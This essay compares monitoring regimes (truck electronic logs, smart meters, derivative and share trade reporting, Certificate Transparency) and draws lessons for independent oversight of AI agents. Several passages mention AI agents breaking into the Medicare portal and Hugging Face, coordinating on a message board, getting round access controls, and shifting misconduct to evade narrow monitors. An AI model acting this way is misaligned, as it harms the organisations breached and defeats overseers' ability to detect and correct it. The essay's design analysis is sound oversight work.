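In 2015, the US Department of Transportation predicted that the electronic log mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) tested the mandate's effects using crash records and data from about four million roadside inspections. Most of the largest trucking companies had adopted electronic logs before the mandate, so it changed little for them. The paper therefore compared changes in small companies' records with changes in large companies' records over the same period. If violations fell by 5 percentage points at small companies and by 1 point at large ones, for example, the method would attribute a 4-point drop to the mandate.

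Compliance with the hours rules improved greatly. But unsafe driving, such as speeding, became more common, and crashes did not fall as the government had predicted. The University of Arkansas' summary of the study, *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*, says the mandate may have contributed to an overall increase in crashes.

The likely explanation is that drivers tried to cover the same distance in less time. Suppose a driver used to cover 720 miles by driving for 12 hours at 60 miles per hour, but recorded only 11 hours, the legal maximum. To go as far in 11 hours, the driver would have to average about 65.5 miles per hour. Scott and colleagues call this "offense displacement", a term from criminology for people switching to another offence when they can no longer get away with the first.

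The finding on hours is stronger than the finding on crashes. Small and large companies may have responded differently to other changes in the freight business around 2018, and the difference would then be wrongly attributed to the mandate. Inspectors who found fewer false logs may also have had more time to look for speeding. However, the government's predicted benefit was small enough for a little extra speeding to cancel it. Crashes involving large trucks killed roughly 4,000 people a year at the time, so 26 deaths would have been less than 1% of the total. FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* reports that the US government could not confirm whether the mandate had improved safety.

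A newer figure seems to support the opposite conclusion. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an organisation of truck inspectors, found that companies cited for tampering with their logging devices had a 56% higher crash rate than others, according to ATA's report. But a company that falsifies logs may also neglect its brakes and hire poorly trained drivers, so the figure doesn't show how many crashes accurate logs would prevent. It is still a good reason to inspect such companies more often.

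Monitoring of AI agents could shift misconduct similarly. If a regulator counted only unauthorised log-ins, a developer could train its agents to avoid them, and the agents might do just as much damage with passwords they were allowed to use. Recording more kinds of behaviour would help, but no list will be complete. Scott and colleagues could detect the shift because the police record speeding and crashes separately from drivers' hours. For agents, the nearest equivalent to a crash record would be reports of harm from organisations such as Hugging Face, and a regulator would have to collect those reports independently of the companies' logs.

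## Smart meters and the privacy of household data

A smart electricity meter records people at home, unlike a tachograph, which records people doing a regulated job. Countries that introduced smart meters had to decide how often to take readings and who could see them. In many parts of the United States, one utility holds all the data, while in Great Britain a separate company transmits the readings and is not meant to be able to read them. With simple cryptography, an operator can add up a street's readings without seeing any individual one.

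### What frequent readings reveal

A smart meter measures a home's electricity use and sends the readings automatically. British meters send a reading for every 30 minutes and Texan meters for every 15, according to *Smart Meter Privacy with Renewable Energy and an Energy Storage Device* (2017). A British home therefore produces 48 readings a day, whereas a visiting meter reader might have taken a few a year.

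Software can work out which appliances a home is using by matching the size and duration of sudden changes in consumption to known devices. Suppose a kettle draws 3 kilowatts for three minutes. In readings taken every minute, consumption jumps by 3 kilowatts and soon drops back, which is easy to recognise. In a half-hourly reading, the kettle adds 0.15 kilowatt-hours, as much as a 300-watt device left on for the whole half hour.

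Longer intervals between readings make appliances harder to detect, but not impossible. *Appliance Detection Using Very Low-Frequency Smart Meter Time Series* (2023) compared several classifiers on readings taken at different intervals. Lengthening the interval from one minute to 30 lowered the average detection score by almost 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best classifier's score fell by 0.15 on average, and kettles were among the appliances that became hardest to detect. *Review of Smart Meter Data Analytics* (2018) cites an earlier finding that detection falls sharply once the interval is longer than about half the time the appliance is on. By that rule, detecting a kettle that runs for three minutes takes a reading about every 90 seconds, but a car that charges for four hours is still easy to detect in half-hourly data.

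Household routines are harder to hide than the use of particular appliances. *BMI* (2020) says that half-hourly readings show when somebody is home but give no reliable information about appliances. The claim about appliances may be too strong given the later results. An observer may also be able to infer working hours, illness or disability from consumption data. A burglar or a spouse's divorce lawyer would learn more from these details than from a list of appliances.

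### Who carries the readings and who keeps them

| Place | Who collects the readings | Who can read them | Extent of the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | A licensed monopoly carries them from the meter | Mainly the household's energy supplier and its agents | Over 70% of meters |
| Germany | A metering operator, through a certified gateway in the building | The metering operator, and others as far as the law or a contract allows | A few per cent of connections at the start of 2025 |
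| Many US areas | The local utility | The same utility | About 72% of all US electricity meters by 2022 |

In Britain, the Data Communications Company (DCC) has a monopoly on linking meters with suppliers and network operators, under a licence first awarded in 2013. Each meter encrypts its consumption readings for the company entitled to them, so DCC is meant to pass them on unread. DCC still knows which company contacted which meter, and when.

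The supplier can decrypt and store the readings, so DCC's independence covers only their delivery. The supplier also analyses the readings and has a commercial interest in its customers' habits, so legal rules have to limit how it uses the data. Under rules described in the UK government's *Smart Metering Implementation Programme*, suppliers must explain which readings they take, why they take them, and what choice the customer has.

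Germany puts more of the protection inside the building, where a gateway stores the meter's readings and sends each recipient only the data it is entitled to. Suppliers can bill customers on a flat tariff from a periodic total, so they do not need the daily pattern of use. The Federal Office for Information Security certifies the gateways. Households can choose their metering operator, although the default is usually the local network company.

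This design took years to deliver. Germany passed the law for it in 2016, but the first certified gateway appeared only in December 2018. In 2021 a court in Münster suspended the order that made the rollout compulsory, because the certified gateways did not yet meet all the legal requirements. Parliament restarted the programme in 2023. Operators must now install smart meters for heavy users and for many homes with solar panels or heat pumps, and other households can ask for one.

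An American utility that installs the meter, reads it, stores the data and sends the bill can trace an error without asking anyone else for records. But a customer who disputes the bill has to rely on the utility's own data. State rules on sharing the data vary. Texas, where customers can choose among competing retailers, has a shared website for meter readings.

### Half-hourly settlement and the right to opt out

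Great Britain is changing how it uses smart meter readings. The electricity market has to work out how much each supplier's customers used in every half hour and what the supplier owes. For most homes it has estimated this from an average daily pattern, so a supplier gained little by persuading customers to run the washing machine at night. Half-hourly settlement uses each home's actual readings instead. SmartestEnergy's *Half-hourly metering milestone* (2026) reports that more than 8.4 million meters, over a quarter of the total, had moved to the new system by May 2026. Suppliers have until 7 May 2027 to move the rest, according to the energy regulator Ofgem (2026).

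The change weakened the consent rules, under which suppliers had needed a household's permission to collect half-hourly readings. Ofgem decided in its *Consultation on access to half-hourly electricity data for settlement purposes* (2019) that suppliers should collect these readings by default, unless the household opts out and gives daily readings instead. Suppliers may use the data for settlement and for forecasting demand, but need separate permission to use it for marketing or to set a customer's price. Ofgem (2022) later confirmed that people who already had a smart meter keep their old rights until they change contract or supplier.

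About half of respondents to the consultation wanted no opt-out. One supplier said 18% of its customers were already refusing to share daily readings, and others feared that heavy evening users would opt out and leave everyone else to share the extra cost. Ofgem kept the opt-out because nobody had shown that the system needed every home's data.

Ofgem also considered two designs that would have given an independent body a larger role. In one, a central organisation would have collected the readings, added them up and later made them anonymous. In the other, a separate service would have replaced each household's identity with a code before suppliers saw the data. Ofgem rejected both, saying their cost and complexity would probably outweigh the benefits. It had little evidence on cost, and one large supplier estimated that either option would add only 0.5–1% to what it was spending on half-hourly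 settlement.

The practical objections were better. Respondents pointed out that nobody could trace an error to a particular meter once the data were anonymous, and that one central store could leak everybody's data at once. An Ofgem survey suggested that people were less willing to share readings with an independent central body than with their supplier. Designers of outside monitoring for AI agents should not assume that users will trust a body simply because it is independent.

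### The price of a separate carrier

DCC is expensive. Ofgem's *DCC Price Control* (2026) puts its costs at £751.4 million for the year to March 2025 and forecasts £7.17 billion over the whole licence. BusinessGreen's *'A new era'* (2026) reports 39 million smart meters, so the annual cost is roughly £19 per meter, and many homes have a second meter for gas. Most of this cost would exist without independence, because a utility that read its own meters would also have to pay for a communications network. But suppliers cannot switch from DCC to a competitor, so Ofgem has to keep DCC's costs down.

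Until now Ofgem has done this by reviewing DCC's past spending and refusing to let it recover money it spent inefficiently. For 2024/25 Ofgem proposed to disallow £30.8 million, but reduced this to £11.2 million, about 1.5% of the total, after accepting further evidence. The penalties for bad service were very small. Industry bodies reported that DCC had achieved 0% service levels in its work on the programme that lets households switch supplier. Ofgem took away the full £182,000 of profit that depended on that measure.

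DCC was also independent of the energy suppliers, but it had conflicts of interest of its own. It belonged to Capita, an outsourcing company, and Ofgem's *Investigation summary and outcome* (2026) found that DCC had broken its licence by awarding a contract to Capita. DCC had already replaced Capita on that contract, and Ofgem found no identifiable harm to consumers. But poor records hampered the investigation into how DCC had chosen its contractors, and Ofgem sometimes had to rely partly on DCC's later explanations. DCC agreed to pay £200,000 and improve its record-keeping.

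The network changed hands in early November 2026. The new licence holder, DCC2, is a not-for-profit subsidiary of the Smart Energy Code Company, which administers the rules for smart metering. Ofgem's *Smart Meter Communication Licensee* says DCC2 will move to majority independent governance and have its costs controlled in advance. Controlling costs in advance should make it harder for DCC2 to spend first and justify the bill later. The independent majority matters because energy suppliers are among the code's members and should not run the company that stands between them and their customers' meters. A body set up to hold AI agents' records would need similar protection from AI companies, and its users might find it just as hard to replace if it performed badly.

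### The Dutch Senate and the Naperville case

The Netherlands first tried to make smart meters compulsory. The original bills would have allowed a fine of up to €17,000 or six months in prison for refusing one, and required network operators to collect electricity readings every 15 minutes. The Dutch consumers' association commissioned a legal study from Tilburg University. As *A Comprehensive Review on Privacy-Preserving Metering in Smart Grid* (2018) recounts, the study concluded that frequent readings violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life.

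In April 2009 the Dutch Senate refused to pass the bills as they stood. The government amended them, and the Senate approved the new version in 2011. Households could now refuse a smart meter, or accept one and have its remote readings switched off. By default, the network operator would read the meter about every two months and at times such as when a customer moved or changed supplier. More frequent readings generally needed the customer's consent. Most households later accepted a smart meter, so making the meters voluntary did not cause the programme to fail.

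The city of Naperville, Illinois, owns the local electricity utility. It installed meters that recorded consumption every 15 minutes, and it stored the data for up to three years. Residents could not choose a meter that did not collect this data, and a residents' group sued. The Seventh Circuit, which had upheld electronic logs for truckers in 2016, ruled in 2018 that collecting the readings was a search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, because they reveal what happens inside a home. The judges rejected the argument that residents had chosen to share the data by buying electricity, because residents had no realistic alternative.

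The court still ruled for the city. It found the search reasonable because the city was not collecting the data to prosecute anyone, the intrusion was limited and a modern grid had public benefits. It warned that its conclusion might change if the city took readings more often, or made them easily available to the police or to officials outside the utility.

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so a private utility could collect the same readings without raising the issue. A government monitor of AI agents in the United States could therefore face a constitutional limit that developers do not. Its monitoring would probably be harder to justify than Naperville's data collection, because transcripts reveal far more than electricity readings and a monitor set up to find wrongdoing looks much more like law enforcement.

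### Adding up readings without seeing them

A network operator often needs to know only how much electricity a street is using. Suppose three homes use 2, 5 and 3 units in a half hour. Before sending its reading, each home adds a secret number, called a mask. The masks are +7, −4 and −3, which add up to zero.

| Home | Units used | Secret mask | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +7 | 9 |
| B | 5 | −4 | 1 |
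| C | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The operator receives 9, 1 and 0 and learns only that the street used 10 units. In general, if home *i* uses *x*ᵢ and adds a mask *m*ᵢ, the operator receives *x*ᵢ + *m*ᵢ. The masks add up to zero, so the sum of these numbers equals the sum of the readings.

The homes can create the masks without a trusted organiser. A and B agree on the number 4, which A adds and B subtracts. A and C do the same with 3, which gives A a mask of +7. A real system would draw the numbers at random from a very large range, so that the operator could not infer the reading from the number sent. It would also use new masks every half hour. If A kept the same mask and sent 12 next time, the operator would know that A's consumption had risen by 3 units.

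The method can give a wrong total if a home loses its connection. Without C, the operator receives 9 and 1 and calculates 10, although A and B used only 7 between them. Practical versions need a way to recover the missing mask. Homes can also work with the operator against a neighbour. If A and C reveal their readings, the operator can subtract them from 10 and find that B used 5. *DREAM* (2012) applies differential privacy to smart meters. This technique adds a little random noise so that people can learn very little about any one home from the published total, though the noise also makes the total less accurate.

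Masked readings cannot be used to investigate a single home. If the homes' readings add up to 10 units but a separate meter on the street's cable shows 12, the operator knows that 2 are missing, but not whether somebody is stealing electricity or a meter is faulty. It also cannot bill each home from the total or tell which one has dangerous wiring. When Ofgem proposed giving suppliers only totals for forecasting, they objected that totals would hide the differences between homes with and without electric cars or batteries, and Ofgem let them use individual readings.

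### What totals could show about AI agents

Longer intervals between meter readings give households some privacy, but this method has no close equivalent for agents. Each reading is an amount of electricity, and a longer interval makes it harder to tell what happened within it. An agent's transcript is mostly text, and a log of every tenth step could still include a password or a letter from a doctor. For similar privacy, a company would have to report counts of events without their content.

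| Question about agents | Is a total enough? |
|---|---|
| How many runs took place without a working monitor? | Yes, if companies count honestly |
| Are attempts to get round access controls becoming more common? | Yes, if everyone uses the same definition |
| Which organisation needs a warning about a break-in? | No |
| Did the agent recognise that it lacked permission? | No |
| Did the traveller authorise this hotel booking? | No |

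Totals work best for frequent events. The break-in at the Australian Medicare portal would have raised a count of unauthorised log-ins by one, and only the transcript could show how it happened. But if attempts by one company's agents to get round access controls tripled in a month, a regulator would have reason to ask for the records of some of those runs.

If five developers masked their incident counts, a regulator would learn the industry total but not whether one company was responsible for nearly all of it. A company could also falsely report zero with little risk of being caught. It would be better to mask the figures of each developer's individual customers and publish the developer's total under its own name, which would protect the customers' privacy and still hold the developer accountable.

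*Smart Grid Communications* (2011) describes a way to split smart meter data into infrequent data that identify the customer, which suppliers need for bills, and frequent technical data that are anonymous. An outside monitor of AI agents could likewise receive regular totals and request a named transcript only when it had a specific reason. Someone would have to keep the transcripts in the meantime. A British smart meter stores 13 months of half-hourly readings in the home, so a customer who disputes a bill has a record independent of the supplier's files. Most users of AI agents have no such copy of their transcripts.

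## Reporting financial trades to central databases

When two firms in the European Union trade a derivative, each must normally report the trade to a database that neither of them runs. If one report is false or careless, it usually won't match the other. For shares and options, the United States built a larger system that records every order from the moment a broker receives it, including orders that never lead to a trade. Exchanges, brokers and politicians have argued for years about who should pay for it and how much it should reveal about investors.

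### One trade, two reports

Suppose a Dutch pension fund and a French bank agree on a ten-year interest rate swap. The bank will pay the fund a fixed 2.5% a year on €100 million, and the fund will pay the bank the current short-term interest rate on the same amount. A swap is a derivative, a contract whose value depends on something else, in this case interest rates. The European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) requires both parties to report the swap by the end of the next working day.

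Both parties to a trade report it to a trade repository, a company that collects such reports under the supervision of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator. A report has about 200 possible fields, including the parties, the amount, the rates, the dates and the current value. The repository first checks each report on its own and rejects it if, for example, a required date is missing. It then looks for the other party's report, which should have the same trade identifier and may be in another repository. When both reports are available, the repositories compare them field by field. If one party reported €100 million and the other €10 million, both are told of the mismatch and must resolve it.

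Regulators can then query the data. The Dutch central bank, for example, could estimate how much collateral the country's pension funds would have to hand over if interest rates rose sharply. ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026) lists daily oversight, compliance checks and crisis response among the uses of EMIR data.

The firms that report trades also pay the repository, much as American trucking companies pay for their logging devices. But if a repository helped one customer falsify a trade, the other party's report of the same trade would still contradict the false one.

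### What a second report reveals

The EU introduced a more detailed reporting format in April 2024. S&P Global (2025), Cappitech's *ESMA Annual Report Provides Anticipated Year One EMIR REFIT Stats* and A-Team Insight give ESMA's figures for the following months.

| Problem | How common it was | Does finding it take a second report? |
|---|---|---|
| File in the wrong format | 0.0047% of files by February 2025 | No |
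| Report rejected for wrong or incomplete data | Down to 1–2.5% over the first year | No |
| No up-to-date valuation | 16.19% of open trades at the end of 2024 | No |
| Implausible end date | About 10–12% during 2024 | No |
| The two parties' reports disagree | 33.91% at the start | Yes |

The most common problem would have gone unnoticed if only one party had reported each trade. However, a disagreement rate of 34% doesn't mean that a third of the data was wrong, because one mismatched field is enough for a trade to count as a disagreement. If a repository compares 50 fields and each disagrees in 0.8% of trades, independently of the others, about 33% of trades will have at least one mismatch.

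If each party to a trade independently gets a particular field wrong 5% of the time, a database with one reporter would have a wrong value in 5% of trades, and nothing would flag them. With two reporters, exactly one would be wrong in 9.5% of trades, and comparing the two reports would flag all of these. Both would be wrong in only 0.25% of trades, and the error would go unnoticed only if they entered the same wrong value. The database with two reporters therefore appears to have more errors, even though far fewer go undetected.

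A mismatch doesn't show which party is wrong, though, and two parties that agree to hide a trade will produce no mismatch. The two reports can also lack independence without collusion. Since 2020, banks have had to report many trades on behalf of smaller non-financial companies, so both reports can come from one bank's computer system.

According to ESMA's 2026 report, most EMIR data quality indicators have improved significantly since the new format took effect. DTCC's *ESMA Data Quality Report Raises the Bar* still lists pairing and matching among the critical weaknesses in EU reporting. DTCC operates a trade repository, so it knows the problem well, but it also has an interest in firms spending more on reporting.

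Double reporting is expensive, and ESMA is looking for ways to simplify it. Under one option, "report once", a firm would no longer send overlapping data on the same trade under several laws. That could save money without weakening the check. Dropping the second party's report would also save money, but it would remove the main way of finding the first party's mistakes.

### The flash crash and the Consolidated Audit Trail

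On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies' shares, fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered much of the loss within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for a cent. The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the US futures regulator took nearly five months to publish their full account of this "flash crash". Investigators had to combine records that exchanges and brokers kept in different formats.

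In July 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, to create the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). They reported that it was fully in place in July 2024, 14 years after the 2010 flash crash.

Suppose an investor asks a broker to buy 1,000 shares, gets 600 and cancels the rest. The CAT would receive roughly these records:

| Event | Who reports it | Main contents |
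|---|---|---|
| Broker receives the order | Broker | Security, quantity, price limit, time, customer code |
| Broker sends it to an exchange | Broker | Destination, time |
| Exchange receives it | Exchange | Sender, time |
| Exchange fills 600 shares | Exchange | Price, quantity, time |
| Investor cancels the other 400 | Broker and exchange | Quantity cancelled, time |

Each record also has an order identifier. The CAT uses these identifiers to link events into a chain, which the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls a "daisy chain", and then gives the whole chain a single identifier. The broker and the exchange both report when an order passes between them, so an order that the broker sent but the exchange never received will leave a broken link.

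Accurate clocks matter too. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that rules the SEC proposed in November 2026 would require most clocks to stay within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards. Two firms' clocks could then differ by up to 100 milliseconds. By contrast, METR's team could only estimate when most of the agents' actions in the Hugging Face attack took place.

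The main argument for the CAT is that it records cancelled orders. In a form of manipulation called spoofing, a trader places orders they intend to cancel, to give others a false impression of supply or demand. The SEC's older system for requesting data from brokers covers only completed trades, so it omits these orders. Only the CAT lets regulators follow orders across all US stock and options markets.

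The CAT does not cover futures. This is an important gap, because the official account of the flash crash put much of the blame on a very large sale of futures. The CAT would have made the share trading much easier to reconstruct, but investigators would still have needed another source for the futures trades.

### Who controls the CAT and who pays

The exchanges and FINRA jointly own the Consolidated Audit Trail through a company, and a FINRA subsidiary runs it. Each exchange has one vote on the governing committee, so a group that owns several exchanges has several votes. FINRA complained in 2025 that four groups held 21 of the 27 votes. Brokers, who supply much of the data and pay much of the cost, can advise the committee but not vote.

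In 2016 the SEC expected the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to process 58 billion records a day and cost about $55.8 million a year. In 2024 it received 154 trillion events, or about 611 billion per trading day, and its first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said costs had "ballooned beyond belief", but the budget was less than five times the estimate, while the volume was more than ten times the forecast. At the 2024 volume, $248 million is about $1.60 per million events. Cost-cutting has since brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million.

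The exchanges' control of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) was a bigger problem than waste. In 2023 the SEC approved a funding plan that let the exchanges pass their entire share of the cost to brokers. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the plan on 25 July 2025. National Law Review's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model* (2025) reports that the court objected to the exchanges passing on all the costs while keeping control, and to the SEC's outdated economic analysis. The challengers, Citadel Securities and the American Securities Association, had also argued that the CAT itself was unlawful, but Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC's 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) explains that the ruling left the system running.

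The SEC approved a new funding plan in March 2026, under which the exchanges, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third. The exchanges may not create a new fee that passes their third directly to brokers. At the 2026 rate in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Miami International Securities Exchange, LLC; Notice of Filing* (Federal Register, 2026), a trade of 1,000 ordinary shares would cost each broker a tenth of a cent. The same challengers sued again, and *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (Cotton, 2026) supported them.

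On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) and pay for it with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would send largely the same data as before, but to the SEC or an organisation it chose. The SEC chairman had told the exchanges in an August letter that the transition would probably last until late 2027 (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*). Public comments are due by 25 January 2027.

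Legis1 reports that FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq, Cboe and SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, all supported funding the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) through Congress. They would obviously benefit from no longer paying the current fees, but the reform would also make the body that sets the CAT's requirements answer for the CAT's budget. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Comment Letter in Response to the SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail Concept Release* argues that this would put the cost under congressional oversight without increasing what taxpayers pay.

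The disadvantage of public funding is that Congress can cut the budget whenever it likes, whereas exchanges cannot easily refuse to fund a system the SEC requires. A public monitor of AI agents that relied on annual votes would not depend on payments from AI companies, but those companies could still lobby legislators over its budget.

### Names, codes and the Constitution

The original plan would have put investors' names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers into the CAT. In 2020 the SEC dropped the social security numbers, full birth dates and account numbers, and in February 2025 it dropped names, addresses and birth years for Americans. In January 2026 it ended all collection of customer information and let the exchanges delete what they already held.

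Regulators can still follow one customer's orders across several brokers with a code. If they need the customer's name, they must ask the broker for it. This takes longer, but a thief who copied the database would not get a ready-made list of investors and their trades. The CAT could probably have worked this way from the start.

Critics want further limits. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, quotes the head of the American Securities Association, who called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" that exposed Americans to warrantless surveillance and foreign hackers. The association nevertheless welcomed the SEC's plan to take control. A government takeover would not by itself solve either problem. Randall also reports that a lapse in the SEC's own handling of sensitive data strengthened calls to remove individual investors'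 identifiers from the CAT.

The constitutional objection is more basic. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *In NCLA Amicus Win, Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC Order* (2025) argues that Congress never authorised the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The group's lawyers also brought a class action in Texas alleging that the CAT's data collection is an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. In February 2026 the court agreed to keep the case on hold until mid-July while the SEC reviewed the system.

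The trucking case supports collecting trading records, since securities trading is also a heavily regulated industry. But the reasoning in the smart meter case counts against it, because the SEC uses trading records to prosecute people and Naperville was not collecting meter readings for that purpose.

### Archegos and the use of data

Archegos Capital Management invested the fortune of its founder, Bill Hwang. It bet on a few companies, mainly through total return swaps, under which a bank pays its client any gain on a share and the client pays the bank any loss. The bank usually buys the share to protect itself, so the client's name does not appear among the shareholders. Archegos made similar bets with several banks, and each bank could see only the bets made with it. When the shares fell in March 2021, Archegos could not pay, and the banks together lost more than $10 billion.

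This was partly a failure to collect data. The US rule requiring firms to report this kind of swap to a repository took effect only in November 2021, but banks in Europe were already reporting such trades. ESMA later used EMIR data to show how Archegos had built up its positions, which suggests that a regulator could have seen at least part of the danger beforehand. Archegos was an American firm outside EMIR, so the European data included only the bank's report of each trade. That was enough here, because the danger came from the total size of the positions and not from errors in individual reports.

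Credit Suisse, which lost about $5.5 billion, had less excuse because it had complete records of its own trades with Archegos, and its risk systems had shown for months that the exposure was far above the bank's limits. Managers discussed the problem but did not make Archegos put up enough collateral in time, so more data about the bank's own trades would not have helped.

A central database therefore needs staff to search it and a rule for what they do with the results. For swaps, the rule might require a regulator to call the banks when one client's combined bets pass a set size. A database of agent records would need similar rules. OpenAI's responders found the agents' message board in June 2026 but let the run continue.

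ESMA says that data quality and data use support each other. An analyst who adds up a bank's exposures, for example, will notice an impossible figure that has sat in the database for months. If nobody used the reports, companies would have less reason to correct them.

### Legal entity identifiers and identifiers for agents

Adding up one client's trades at six banks is easy only if all six identify the client the same way. EMIR reports use the legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code for a company, fund or other organisation. Regulators created the system after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008 and they struggled to work out who had dealt with which of its many subsidiaries. Anyone can look up a code for free and find the organisation's official name, address and, in many cases, its parent company.

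The last two characters are check digits. To test a code, a computer replaces A with 10, B with 11 and so on, then divides the resulting number by 97. A valid code leaves a remainder of 1, and a typing mistake almost always changes the remainder. The test cannot detect when someone enters a valid code for the wrong company. At the end of 2024, 1.36% of eligible EMIR records had a wrong entry for the organisation legally responsible for the report.

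An equivalent for AI agents would have to handle much faster change. A company may keep the same legal identity for decades, but it can start a thousand copies of an agent in a minute and replace the model behind them the next day. One code per agent would be too vague. A useful record would identify the responsible company, the agent's version, tools and permissions, and the particular run.

No central office has to issue the billions of codes that identify trades. The firm that creates a code starts with its own LEI and adds up to 32 characters it has not used before. A deployer could number its agents' runs in the same way. The record would also need separate entries for the developer, the deployer and the user, because any of them might be responsible for a mistake. The user's entry should be a code, as in the CAT.

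The agent identifiers that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 could include a company's legal entity identifier (LEI), which websites could read when its agent visits. But LEIs are public, so anyone could copy one and pass off their agent as another company's. To prevent this, the LEI would need a digital signature, like the data that a tachograph exports.

### Where a second reporter could help

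The main difficulty with a central database of agent actions would be reading the records, not handling their number. If OpenAI's internal coding agents completed 20 million runs in five months, with 100 tool calls each, they would produce about 13 million calls a day, while the CAT takes in about 611 billion events a day. But analysing each transcript in the Hugging Face investigation cost about $300 in model use. At the CAT's 2025 budget, that would pay for nearly 190 million events.

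Trade records are easy to process because everyone has agreed in advance what they should contain. Some of an AI agent's actions are almost as standardised, and another organisation already records them for its own reasons.

| What the agent does | Who could confirm it | What they could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for a hotel | Bank and hotel | Amount, recipient, time |
| Sends an email | Email provider | Sender, recipient, time |
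| Logs in to a website | Website | Account, pages requested, time |
| Uses another company's model | Model provider | The full input and output |
| Deletes a file on the deployer's server | Perhaps a cloud host | Usually very little |
| Concludes that it has permission | Nobody | Nothing |

Payments are the best place to start. If the deployer reports that an agent paid a hotel €240 and the bank reports €420 under the same run number, someone should look at the transcript. A payment that only the bank reports would be more worrying, because the deployer's recording could have failed or somebody could have deleted part of the record. This comparison only works if the bank knows that an agent made the payment, so the agent would need its own card or credentials instead of the traveller's. Even matching reports would not show that the traveller had agreed to the price.

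A second reporter is less useful in a break-in, because an intruding agent will not provide its run number. Services Australia did not notice the intrusion into its Medicare portal, so it would have had nothing to report. Websites could send all their traffic to a central database, but the database would then contain the browsing history of everyone who used those sites.

It would be better to let victims request searches of AI companies' records. An organisation that noticed suspicious log-ins could send their times and network addresses to an independent body, which would ask the companies to look for a match. This might have led Hugging Face to OpenAI sooner. The companies would have to keep complete connection logs and answer honestly, but the independent body would not need a copy of everyone's activity.

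Records can be compared most fully when the deployer and the model provider are separate companies, because both see the text that passes between them. If the deployer later removed an embarrassing instruction from its transcript, the provider's copy would still contain it, unless the two had agreed that the provider would store nothing. When one company is both developer and deployer, as OpenAI was in the Hugging Face attack, that second copy doesn't exist.

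## Tamper-evident public logs, from web certificates to AI agents

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that record the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Anyone can search the logs for a false certificate, and mathematical checks make it very hard for a log's operator to change or remove an entry unnoticed. Several researchers want to build similar logs for AI agents. A company would keep its own transcripts, and outsiders would hold short fingerprints of them that would expose any later changes.

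### The DigiNotar breach

When someone opens their bank's website, the browser must check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site sends a certificate, a file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. A company called a certificate authority checks the site's identity and signs the file. Browsers trust many authorities, and in 2011 almost any of them could issue a working certificate for any website.

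That summer, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and created false certificates for Google and many other sites. Someone then used one of them to intercept the traffic of Google users in Iran. MIT Technology Review reports that more than 300,000 internet addresses, almost all Iranian, encountered it. DigiNotar had known about the breach since at least 19 July, according to Laurie's *Certificate Transparency*, but the public learned of it only in late August. The breach was discovered publicly because Google's browser, Chrome, had a built-in list of Google's real keys and warned a user in Iran. Most other websites had no such protection.

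Investigators found at least 531 false certificates, but DigiNotar had no complete record of them, so browser makers couldn't block them one by one. ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip* explains that the only remedy was to stop trusting DigiNotar altogether, which caused serious problems for Dutch websites with genuine certificates. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

### Issuers, logs, monitors and browsers

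Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency so that website owners could find false certificates without relying on the issuer's records. Before issuing a certificate, a certificate authority submits it to several logs. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a set time, usually a day. The authority attaches these promises to the certificate, and Chrome rejects new certificates that lack them. Programs called monitors read every new entry, and a bank can set a monitor to alert it whenever a certificate with the bank's name appears.

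In September 2015 the logs exposed a false certificate for google.com from Symantec, one of the largest authorities. EFF, a digital rights group, noted that this was the first such certificate anyone had discovered through the logs. Symantec said employees had created it during internal testing, and fired some of them. Google then found more false certificates that Symantec had not disclosed, and required it to log every certificate it issued from June 2016. After a researcher found further problems in 2017, browser makers decided to phase out Symantec's certificates. Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert.

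The logs supplied the evidence, but Symantec lost its business because browser makers could refuse its certificates.

### Hashes, hash chains and Merkle trees

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Someone who received the hash of a transcript in June can therefore check whether the transcript the company hands over in December is the same one.

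In a hash chain, each record contains the hash of the record before it. If someone edits record 3, its hash no longer matches the one in record 4. Updating record 4 to match changes that record's hash too, which breaks the link to record 5, and so on to the end. A company could still recompute the whole chain, so the chain protects against the company only if an outsider holds a recent hash. Checking a long chain is also slow, because to prove that record 3 belongs to a chain of a million records, the company would have to supply the 999,997 records after it.

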